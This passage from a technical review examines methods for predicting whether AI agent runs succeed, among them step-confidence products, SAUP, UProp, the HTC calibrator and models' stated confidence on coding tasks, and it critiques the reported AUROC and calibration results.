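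The same experiments tested the running product of stated step confidences as an estimate of whether the whole run would succeed. On 300 HotpotQA questions, which the Qwen2.5-32B agent answered by searching articles, the product had an AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.562 for the step number alone, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number had the higher AUROC, with 0.755 against the product's 0.732 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.662 for Llama.

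The product falls with every step whatever happens in the run, so part of its apparent skill on long tasks comes from tracking length. Its values were also poorly calibrated on ALFWorld, with a TC-ECE of 0.193 for Qwen against 0.021 for the step number. By the default definition, the step confidences there were too low at all 50 steps. Underconfidence and dependence between steps then both make the product too low. An agent that is right at 97% of steps but states 72% confidence at each would have a product of about 0.001 after twenty steps.

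### When a wrong step can be repaired

Agents often recover from mistakes. A coding agent may edit the wrong function, see a test fail, undo the edit and then solve the task. The wrong edit is labeled 0, so the product of the step labels is 0, but the outcome label is 1. The chain rule still gives the chance of a run without mistakes, but that no longer equals the chance of success.

On ALFWorld, 201 of Qwen's 512 runs contained a step that lengthened the remaining plan. The plan later returned to its length before the mistake in 60% of these runs, but only 10% succeeded. Llama's figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used to undo the mistake, which count toward the 50-step limit. That is plausible, but harder games would also produce more mistakes and more failures, and this comparison does not separate the two causes.

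The assumption is also wrong in the other direction, because a run can fail without a wrong step. Qwen's overall success rate of 51.4% implies that about 68 of its 311 runs with no wrong steps failed. Under the default definition, an agent can walk back and forth until it runs out of steps without taking a wrong one, as long as it doesn't get further from the goal.

One way to restore the product is to redefine success at a step. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if the task can still be completed after step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Opening the wrong file then counts as a success, because the agent can open another, while emailing confidential data to a stranger may count as a failure. With these labels, $Y = \prod_t Y_t$ holds by definition. The coin example, in which the two steps never both succeed, is no longer a counterexample. The task is impossible from the start, so step 1 is labeled 0 in every run and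 a confidence of 1/2 is miscalibrated.

Lin and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that the new labels remove the problem of combining step estimates. Suppose a single coin flip decides both steps of a run, so that both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Both labels are then 1 on heads and 0 on tails. A confidence of 1/2 is calibrated at each step, so the product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. Once the task can no longer be completed, every later label is also 0, so multiplying the marginal rates counts the same failure again at each later step. The product is correct only when the factors are survival factors, each the probability that the task can still be completed after a step, given that it could be completed before it.

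The new labels are also hard to obtain, because nobody can see during a run whether it can still succeed, and estimating that chance is the original problem. An evaluator could restart the agent many times from the same state and count the successes, but would then have to decide what success rate counts as "can be completed". An agent that chooses partly at random might complete almost any run once in a thousand attempts.

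### SAUP: weighting the steps by the agent's situation

Some methods combine step scores without treating them as probabilities to be multiplied. SAUP, short for situation awareness uncertainty propagation, which Qiwei Zhao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, starts from the idea that the same uncertainty is more serious at some steps than at others. It is designed for agents that write a thought, take an action and read an observation at each step. Every step $n$ gets an uncertainty $U_n$ and a weight $W_n$ that depends on the agent's situation, and the uncertainty of a run with $N$ steps is a weighted root mean square:

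$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(W_n U_n)^2}$$

Squaring makes large values count for more. For four steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the ordinary mean is 0.30 and the root mean square with equal weights is 0.46. Giving the last step a weight of 2 and the others 2/3 each raises the root mean square to 0.90, while giving the last step 0.4 and the others 1.2 each lowers it to 0.21. The weights can therefore matter more than the uncertainties. This weighted value is a score for ranking runs, and turning it into a probability requires recalibration.

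One version of SAUP learns the weights with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state (here, the agent's situation) from a sequence of measurements. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) object in *UProp* that this requires labelled data from the domain where the method will run.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested weights of this kind when they compared signals on customer-service tasks. They measured each step's uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens. To measure the situation, they turned messages into vectors with a small language model, then measured the distance from the original task to the current conversation and from each observation to the action before it. They weighted steps by these distances, by position in the run, by both, or by the states of a hidden Markov model fitted without labels.

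The best weighting had an average AUROC of 0.434 over fifteen combinations of model and domain, compared with 0.426 when all weights were equal. The hidden Markov model beat equal weights in only seven of the fifteen. A simpler score, the probability of the last action's text, averaged 0.53. Results barely changed when the weights were made equal, which suggests that these weights added little and that the step scores were poor to begin with. Bouchard and Chauhan say the test is not evidence for or against SAUP itself, because their recordings had no separate thoughts and no labels for the agent's situation.

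Taking a root mean square instead of a plain mean doesn't reliably help either. Duan and colleagues tried both with seven uncertainty scores and averaged the results over five models. On operating-system tasks, the plain mean gave a higher AUROC for all seven scores. On questions that require several searches, the root mean square was slightly better for six.

### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

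UProp addresses a different weakness of step scores. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open auth.py or session.py, and then always edits the file it opened. Once it has opened a file, its choice of which file to edit looks certain, but at the start of the run each file was equally likely to be edited.

Duan and colleagues describe this with entropy. If $x$ is the task and $y_t$ the decision at step $t$, then

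$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

The intrinsic part is the uncertainty left at this step when all earlier decisions are fixed. The extrinsic part is inherited from those decisions and consists of mutual information, the amount by which learning one decision reduces the uncertainty about another. In the example, the second step has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0 and an extrinsic uncertainty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The formula leaves out observations because Duan and colleagues assume that the environment always responds to the same decisions in the same way.

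UProp adds both parts over all steps. By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole run is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone, although the paper equates it with UProp's sum. The agent in the example makes one random choice, so its run has an entropy of 0.69, but UProp's sum is 1.39. The sum is better understood as a score that counts an early uncertain choice again at each later decision that depends on it.

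Exact mutual information would require exploring every possible course of the run, so UProp works from samples. At each step, the agent proposes ten decisions, carries out one of them chosen at random and moves on, until the run ends. The whole procedure is repeated ten times. The intrinsic part comes from the log-probabilities of the ten proposals. For the part inherited from the previous step, the estimate is

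$$-\ln \sum_{n} K\bigl(d(y_{t-1}^{(n)}, y_{t-1}^{(k)})\bigr)$$

where $y_{t-1}^{(k)}$ is the decision that the agent carried out, $y_{t-1}^{(n)}$ are the sampled proposals, $d$ is the distance between two actions as strings of text, and $K$ shrinks as that distance grows. UProp then divides the total by a factor that corrects for the length of the run. To assess a particular answer, it uses only the sampled runs that ended with that answer.

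The estimate no longer includes the current decision $y_t$. It measures only how widely the previous proposals were scattered, on the assumption that scattered proposals make the next decision less certain. Two search terms therefore add inherited uncertainty even if they lead to the same article. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since a run of twenty steps requires about 2,000 proposed decisions and ten complete passes through the environment.

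Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on 144 Linux tasks from AgentBench, a collection of agent benchmarks, and on 200 questions from StrategyQA, which the models answered by searching Wikipedia. They compared UProp with existing scores averaged over steps. Predictive entropy, the average negative log-probability of the sampled decisions, was the strongest of these existing scores on both benchmarks.

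| Average AUROC over five models | Linux tasks | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.575 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.748 | 0.593 |
| UProp | 0.771 | 0.628 |

UProp had the highest AUROC for four of the five models on each benchmark. Predictive entropy scored higher for Qwen2.5-72B on the Linux tasks (0.707 against 0.704) and for GPT-3.5-Turbo on StrategyQA (0.623 against 0.604). The results have no confidence intervals. With 144 tasks, a single AUROC of this size has a standard error of about 0.04, although comparisons on the same tasks are more precise. Each task contributes one scored answer, so UProp's lead may come from detecting which tasks are hard.

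Removing the extrinsic part of UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence that inherited uncertainty is essential. But for four of the five models, the remaining part did worse than predictive entropy averaged over the steps, so the ablation compares UProp with a weak alternative. The full method beat averaged predictive entropy by 5.4 points for Gemma-2-27B, 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and about one for each of the two GPT models, but did not improve on it for Qwen2.5-72B.

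## Calibrators trained on the token-probability trace

Averages, minimums and UProp combine token probabilities by a formula fixed in advance. A trained calibrator computes many summaries of the same probabilities and learns from labelled runs how much weight to give each. Jiaxin Zhang, Caiming Xiong and Chien-Sheng Wu of Salesforce AI Research introduced one such calibrator, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (ICML 2026).

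### From log-probabilities to an estimate

HTC groups the log-probabilities of all tokens in a finished run by step and reduces them to 48 numerical features, however long the run was. A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success.

For step $t$ with $n_t$ tokens, let $r_{t,i}$ be the confidence of token $i$, such as its probability. Let $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ be the mean and standard deviation of these confidences, and $x_t$ the average probability of the most likely token at each position. HTC also rescales the confidences in a step so that they sum to 1, $\pi_{t,i} = r_{t,i}/\sum_j r_{t,j}$, and computes their entropy:

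$$H_t = -\sum_i \pi_{t,i}\ln \pi_{t,i}$$

The 48 features summarize such quantities over the $T$ steps of the run. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Features | Example | Why it might carry information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across steps | 19 | Largest drop, $\min_t (x_{t+1}-x_t)$ | The agent may have met something unexpected |
| First and last step | 14 | Final confidence, $x_T$ | The agent may doubt its answer |
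| Stability | 10 | Mean spread, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t/\mu_t$ | A few doubtful tokens may sit among confident ones |
| Run structure | 5 | Step count, $T/10$ | Long runs may reflect repeated failed attempts |

In the earlier run of four 50-token steps, every token has a probability of 0.99 except one file name at 0.2. If no other name was more likely, the average confidences of the steps are 0.99, 0.974, 0.99 and 0.99. The average is the same in the first and last steps, and its largest drop is only 0.016. The spread within a step shows the doubtful choice much more clearly, since it is 0.11 in the second step and 0 in the others.

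Some of the 48 features are redundant. Four pairs are identical by their published definitions. For example, "attention spread" and "token volatility" are both $\sigma_t/\mu_t$ averaged over steps. (The features with "attention" in their names do not use the model's attention weights.) The average change between steps equals $(x_T - x_1)/(T-1)$ because the intermediate values cancel, so a dip that the agent recovers from does not affect it.

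The regression has the same form as a linear probe, with the 48 features in place of the activations. HTC-Full adds a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ to the training loss, where $w_j$ are the regression weights. This shrinks all the weights but keeps every feature. HTC-Reduced instead uses $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Because the regression is trained on outcome labels, it learns the probability scale and the ranking together.

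Several features, such as the final confidence and the step count, are known only after the run ends. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting versions of HTC to unfinished runs as an early warning, but they did not test one.

### Why the fitted model is small

Computing the features takes milliseconds, and fitting the regression takes less than a second. Collecting the labelled runs takes most of the time, because each one requires a full attempt by the agent, with its model and tool calls, and then a judgement of the result. Zhang and colleagues had at most 500 runs per benchmark.

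A model with many parameters can fit the noise in a sample this small. HTC-Full has 49 parameters, one weight for each of its 48 features and a constant. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two neural networks that read the raw sequence of log-probabilities, an LSTM with about 4,000 to 6,000 parameters and a transformer with about 3,000 to 5,000. They also gave the 48 features to three more flexible models: a small neural network, boosted decision trees and a Gaussian process. They varied the amount of data from 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. HTC had a lower average error than all five alternatives and varied much less between fits. The paper shows these results only as curves, and its samples are too small to show whether the neural networks would overtake HTC with more data.

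Even 49 parameters can be too many when there are few runs to train on. GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require browsing and several tools, had only 165 runs. On it, HTC-Reduced kept an average of 4.8 features and had an AUROC of 0.686, against 0.620 for HTC-Full. HTC-Reduced had a lower ECE and Brier score than HTC-Full on all eight benchmarks and a higher AUROC on seven.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor using all the features is at least as good as the best one using only the last step's confidence, but a predictor fitted to a few hundred runs may do worse. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions), HTC-Full had an AUROC of 0.617, slightly below the 0.628 achieved by the last step's average confidence after temperature scaling.

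The paper also gives a bound on how much worse the penalized model can do on new runs than on its training runs. For $d$ features and $n$ runs, the main term is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(2d)/n}$. Doubling the features from 48 to 96 raises this term by only 7%, while halving the term takes four times as many runs. The bound is too loose to predict performance. With 400 runs, the main term for log loss is 0.30 even if the absolute weights sum to only 1 and no feature exceeds 1.

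### Results on eight benchmarks

The benchmarks besides SimpleQA, HLE and GAIA were HotpotQA and StrategyQA (questions that take several facts to answer), MATH500 (competition maths), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). GPQA supplied 448 runs, and every other benchmark except GAIA supplied 500. The agents ran in smolagents, a framework in which the model calls tools by writing Python code. A Gemini model judged the answers. Each estimate came from a calibrator trained on four fifths of the benchmark's runs, excluding the run being estimated.

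| Benchmark and score | Stated confidence | Last-step average | Last-step average, temperature-scaled | Whole-run average, temperature-scaled | HTC-Full | HTC-Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, ECE | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| SimpleQA, Brier | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| SimpleQA, AUROC | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.691 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
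| GPQA, ECE | 0.454 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| GPQA, Brier | 0.523 | 0.413 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| GPQA, AUROC | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.643 | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| HLE, ECE | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| HLE, Brier | 0.531 | 0.561 | 0.278 | 0.277 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| HLE, AUROC | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.570 | 0.617 | 0.644 |

HTC-Reduced had the best value in every row. On the other five benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.665 on StrategyQA to 0.816 on MATH500. HTC also outperformed the baselines for each of six models on SimpleQA and for a second agent framework, OAgents, on GPQA.

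The most striking difference is in ECE on HLE, 0.031 against more than 0.43 for the temperature-scaled averages, but it is weak evidence that the features are useful. The unscaled last-step average had an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561. If the agent was overconfident throughout, subtracting the squared ECE from the Brier score leaves $0.561 - 0.686^2 \approx 0.09$, which is the variance of the outcomes when about 10% of runs succeed. Temperature scaling can only lower high confidences towards 0.5, so it could not reach 10%. A constant estimate of 10% for every question would have had an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of about 0.09, the same Brier score as HTC-Reduced.

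In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrongly answered an HLE question about the pitch of a German folk song. Its last-step confidence was 0.973, and HTC's estimate was 0.052. About nine in ten HLE answers are wrong, so HTC could give a low estimate there without detecting anything specific to the run. An example from SimpleQA is stronger evidence because most answers there are right. The agent answered that Barcelona took no corners in a 2006 match, when they took three. Its last-step confidence was 0.747, and HTC's estimate was 0.121. A few selected examples cannot show how often HTC gives low estimates to confident wrong answers.

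A simple average of token probabilities is a fairer baseline for HTC if its probability scale can also be adjusted. Mammen and colleagues, who used HTC as a comparison for their probes, fitted a logistic regression to each run's average token probability. They tested three open coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. HTC had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task (0.575 to 0.800, against 0.454 to 0.702) and the lower Brier score in eight, but the lower ECE in only four. HTC's extra features therefore improved the ranking of runs, but the one-variable regression was calibrated about as well.

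### What the feature groups add

Zhang and colleagues tested the groups separately and in combination on 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks. They also trained a General Agent Calibrator on these seven benchmarks for use on GAIA.

| Features used | Number | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 0.843 | 0.147 | 0.033 |
| All except structure | 43 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0.043 |
| Stability | 10 | 0.828 | 0.155 | 0.036 |
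| First and last step | 14 | 0.823 | 0.156 | 0.037 |
| Changes across steps | 19 | 0.794 | 0.170 | 0.034 |
| Structure | 5 | 0.783 | 0.173 | 0.054 |

The standard deviations of these AUROCs are between 0.01 and 0.02, so the ranking of the top rows is uncertain. Removing the structure group lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that the other features already contain most of its information. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the groups complement one another and that none is marginal.

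The overlap arises because the entropy features, which belong to the other groups, mostly measure length. If the tokens of a step have similar confidences, $H_t$ is close to $\ln n_t$, the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the 50-token example, the doubtful file name lowers the entropy from 3.91 to 3.90, while doubling the length of the step adds 0.69.

Such measures are also among the strongest predictors. Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC-Reduced five times on each of the eight benchmarks. The feature with the largest weight was the average or the variation in the number of tokens per step in 7 of the 40 fits, and an entropy in another 8. The weights don't reliably show why runs failed, because the penalty can keep either of two nearly identical features and drop the other.

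### Did HTC separate runs of the same task?

The structure group scored 0.783 using only the number of steps and four measures of the steps' token counts, with no token probabilities. Longer runs may fail because the agent is floundering, or because hard questions take longer and agents fail them more often.

Pooling the benchmarks also inflates apparent skill, because success rates differ between them. The paper's ECE and Brier scores imply rates of roughly 10% on HLE, 40% on GPQA and 70% to 90% on the other five. At these rates, a score that only identified the benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.81, close to the 0.843 of the full model with all 48 features. The full model's AUROC on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.617 to 0.788, which better indicates its skill within one kind of task.

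Even those figures compare runs on different questions. Zhang and colleagues had one run per question, and Mammen and colleagues had one per task, so neither set of results can show whether HTC detected failing runs or hard questions.

Token probabilities may reflect difficulty too. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that patterns in token-level entropy helped predict, before any attempt, how hard a task would be for an agent, although the predictions did not transfer reliably to new benchmarks. Removing the length features from HTC would therefore not be enough to exclude difficulty.

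*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* provides the closest measurement on repeated runs, though it used text and length features instead of token probabilities. Across 6,727 complete LiveClawBench runs, these features had a pooled AUROC of 0.726 and a within-task AUROC of 0.587. The success rate of the same model's other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding the text and length features to that success rate raised the pooled AUROC to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103. HTC's features might do better, since they include information that the text lacks. A direct test would measure HTC's within-task AUROC on repeated runs.

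So far, HTC is better supported as a way to decide which answers to check first than as a diagnosis of what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues interpret a heavy weight on the last step, for example, as a sign that a hesitant conclusion marks a failed run, but they did not check such interpretations against runs in which people had marked the actual mistake.

### A proposal to search for temporal patterns

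HTC's designers chose its features by hand. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, a plan presented at the ACL conference's student workshop, suggests searching for informative patterns automatically. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a quantity changes over time. One such rule requires that confidence never fall by 0.25 or more from one step to the next:

$$G_{[0,T]}\,(\Delta c_t > -0.25)$$

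Here $G$ means "at every step in this interval" and $\Delta c_t$ is the change in confidence. Mao illustrates the rule with two seven-step runs. The successful run has an average confidence of 0.934 and no large drop. The failed run averages 0.884, but its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth step and then recovers. Each rule also has a margin, which is how far the worst step is from breaking the rule and is negative if the step breaks it. The margin is 0.18 for the successful run and −0.09 for the failed one. A small classifier would use the margins of many rules as its features.

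This rule only puts a threshold on the largest drop, which HTC already includes. Rules that depend on the kind of action would be new. One might require confidence to stay above 0.5 whenever the agent moves from searching to writing up its findings. The search would consider many candidate rules, so with only a few hundred labelled runs, some would separate successes from failures by chance.

Mao's evidence for confidence patterns comes from reasoning about single questions without tools. On the causal-reasoning benchmark CLadder, the full method had an ECE of 0.035 and a Brier score of 0.172, compared with 0.057 and 0.178 for a simpler version that also used temporal rules. Tests on agents, including a comparison with HTC, are planned but have not been run.

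## Stated confidence before, during and after a run

Unlike HTC and the formulas before it, stated confidence requires no token probabilities. The number a model gives depends on how the question is worded, when in the run it is asked, and whether the agent itself or a fresh copy of the model answers.

### Ways of asking

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, worded their requests for confidence differently for short and long tasks. For short Python problems, they warned the model that predicting success and then failing would be a very costly mistake, then asked for its confidence from 0% to 100%. For long tasks, they told the agent to try its best but said they would judge the accuracy of its estimates, not its success. That instruction may change how an agent works, so the results may not fully carry over to ordinary use.

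*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that when models were asked how long a task would take, replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question shifted their forecasts by around 10%. Estimates of success could also be sensitive to such small changes in wording.

Most agent studies use a scale from 0 to 100, although models mostly pick the same few round numbers on it.

The agent can state its confidence as a number in the message in which it acts or in reply to a separate request. *Last Step Matters* compares three ways of collecting this number, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two web-research benchmarks. The agent gave it alongside its tool call, in marked tags between its reasoning and the call, or in an extra call to the model after each step. All three methods predicted failure poorly early in the run and much better at the end. An extra call takes more computation but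 doesn't change the agent's own messages. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko copied finished sessions so they could put different questions to different copies.

Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent to rate its own run, while Kaddour and colleagues used fresh instances of the model. The working agent has the whole history of the run, including the reasoning behind any mistake, whereas a fresh instance has only what the evaluator provides and must look up the rest.

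### From "I know" to "I succeed"

The idea of asking a model to predict its own success comes from work on single questions. In the Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on two such predictions.

P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer. Without examples in the prompt, these scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, but less for code and worked maths solutions than for short answers.

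P(IK), "the probability that I know", is the model's estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly, made before it proposes an answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". They considered having the model write a percentage in steps of ten, but found no major gain on unfamiliar tasks in early experiments, so they added an extra output to the model. The original P(IK) was therefore closer to a probe than to a stated confidence, although the training changed the whole model.

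After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that the model might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions depended at least partly on what the particular model knew.

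Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents and called the result P(IS), "the probability that I succeed". A model can answer a trivia question if it knows the fact, but a coding agent must also find the right files, interpret command output and stop at the right time. The "I" in P(IS) is also looser. It refers to any agent built on the same model, and the agent estimating success can have different instructions from the one doing the task.

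### Fresh assessors on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro. The required changes averaged 107 lines across 4.1 files, and a run could last about 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Fresh instances of the same model assessed each attempt, so the assessors differed only in the information and instructions they were given. All assessors had read-only access, to keep them from seeing test results.

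| Assessor | Information | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective | Issue and original repository, with its version history | Explore the repository, then estimate |
| Mid-run | The run up to 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps | Judge the approach and look for signs of confusion |
| Retrospective | Issue, finished patch and patched repository | Review the patch, then estimate |
| Bug-finding | Same as retrospective | Search for flaws, report them, then estimate |

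The retrospective assessor did not see the run that produced the patch, so its job was more like code review than like an agent reflecting on its own work. The results before and after the run are below, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate, prospective | 70% | 99% | 64% |
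| Mean estimate, retrospective | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate, bug-finding | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, prospective | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC, retrospective | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| AUROC, bug-finding | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Every mean estimate was far above the base rate. Gemini's prospective estimates were so close to 100% that they hardly distinguished between tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful runs were below 0.3.

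The bug-finding assessor had the lowest Brier score of the three assessors in the table for every model, with 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always stating the base rate would have scored better for all three models, with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively.

The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro also limit how high an AUROC can go. In the worst case considered earlier, 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were actually correct patches. A perfect reviewer would rate those 30 as highly as the 35 recorded successes, so its AUROC would be only 0.77. Bad labels could make the assessors look less skilled than they are, though a measured 0.58 is well below 0.77.

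### Does seeing the patch make the estimate worse?

The prospective assessor had a higher AUROC than the retrospective one for all three models, by 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If there were no real difference and the three comparisons were independent, the prospective assessor would still come out ahead in all three one time in eight. The comparisons are not independent, because the models worked on the same tasks. An evaluator would need far more data, roughly 2,000 tasks, to detect a true difference of 0.04 four times out of five, based on GPT's intervals and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROCs.

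Kaddour and colleagues propose anchoring as the cause. An assessor that sees a coherent patch may check only whether the code looks right, and neglect how hard the task is and what the patch might have missed. This fits the qutebrowser case described earlier, in which the reviewer dismissed a correct concern after reading plausible code.

To test whether models also favour their own work, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini assess each other's patches on a sample of 25 tasks. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT's patches did pass more often over the full 100 tasks, so GPT's preference for its own patches may not be favouritism. Both models were also overconfident about each other's patches, so favouritism can't fully explain the overconfidence.

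Retrospective estimates can do much better on other kinds of task. On deep-research questions, which an agent answers by searching the web, *Last Step Matters* reports an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that agents stated at the final step. Those agents could still see the evidence they had gathered, whereas the patch reviewers saw neither the run nor any test results.

### Lower estimates or a better ranking?

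The bug-finding instruction is meant to counter anchoring by making the reviewer look for reasons to reject the patch. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the agent had to make search results include a new identifier, but its patch failed. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields the program requests. The standard reviewer found this consistent with the existing code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced what happened next, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

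Over all 100 tasks, the instruction lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when most estimates are too high, lowering them improves ECE even if it doesn't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. If the estimate for one run drops from 0.90 to 0.78 and the estimate for another drops from 0.70 to 0.58, both move closer to a base rate of 0.35, but their order and the gap between them stay the same. The ranking improves only if estimates for failed runs drop further than those for successful runs.

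Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop separately for each outcome.

| | Drop on successful runs | Drop on failed runs | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the drop was nearly uniform, and the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Platt scaling of the standard reviewer's estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far below the bug-finding prompt's 0.30, without a second and more expensive review. Kaddour and colleagues do not state whether they fitted and tested the scaling on separate runs. They probably used the same ones, because even perfect estimates would usually have an ECE above 0.01 on 100 new runs. Even so, the bug-finding prompt was poorly calibrated, since a constant estimate near GPT's base rate would also have had a lower ECE. The 0.01 mainly shows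 that the scale of the estimates is easy to correct.

For Gemini and Claude, the estimates for failed runs dropped further, and AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.09. Kaddour and colleagues call this a genuinely better signal, but neither difference in the drops is significant, so their claim is stronger than the data support. The prompt's clear practical advantage is that it needs no labelled runs. Someone who has labels can recalibrate instead, or train the agent's stated confidence on run outcomes, as Hathidara does.

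Asking several models does not easily solve the problem either. In the prospective condition, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44 tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Combining estimates from before and after

A prospective and a retrospective estimate use different information, so combining them might predict success better than using either alone. Kaddour and colleagues combined them by taking the average, the lower or the higher of the two.

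| Combination | GPT: AUROC, ECE | Gemini: AUROC, ECE | Claude: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.57, 0.36 |
| Lower estimate | 0.57, 0.32 | 0.53, 0.65 | 0.54, 0.31 |
| Higher estimate | 0.68, 0.44 | 0.51, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.46 |

Taking the lower estimate gave the best calibration of the three, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the more cautious assessor is usually right when the two disagree. At base rates between 22% and 35%, however, the lower of two inflated estimates will usually be closer to the outcome even if the cautious assessor noticed nothing the other missed. The AUROCs for GPT and Claude also count against the conclusion, because the higher estimate ranked their runs best. Taking the higher estimate gives a run a low score only if both assessors doubted it, which may be better evidence of failure than one assessor's doubt. GPT's 0.68 is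 the highest AUROC among all the methods tested, but it has no published confidence interval, and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest using prospective estimates to choose which tasks to attempt and bug-finding reviews to decide which patches to accept, but they did not test this. Choosing tasks this way relies on the advantage of prospective estimates, and accepting patches this way would still require recalibration, since the bug-finding estimates remained 20 to 40 points too high.

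### Confidence that falls whatever the outcome

The mid-run assessors read the same runs at three points. In the table, their estimates are between those made before the run and those made from the finished patch.

| Time of estimate | GPT: mean, AUROC | Gemini: mean, AUROC | Claude: mean, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 25% of steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
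| 50% of steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |

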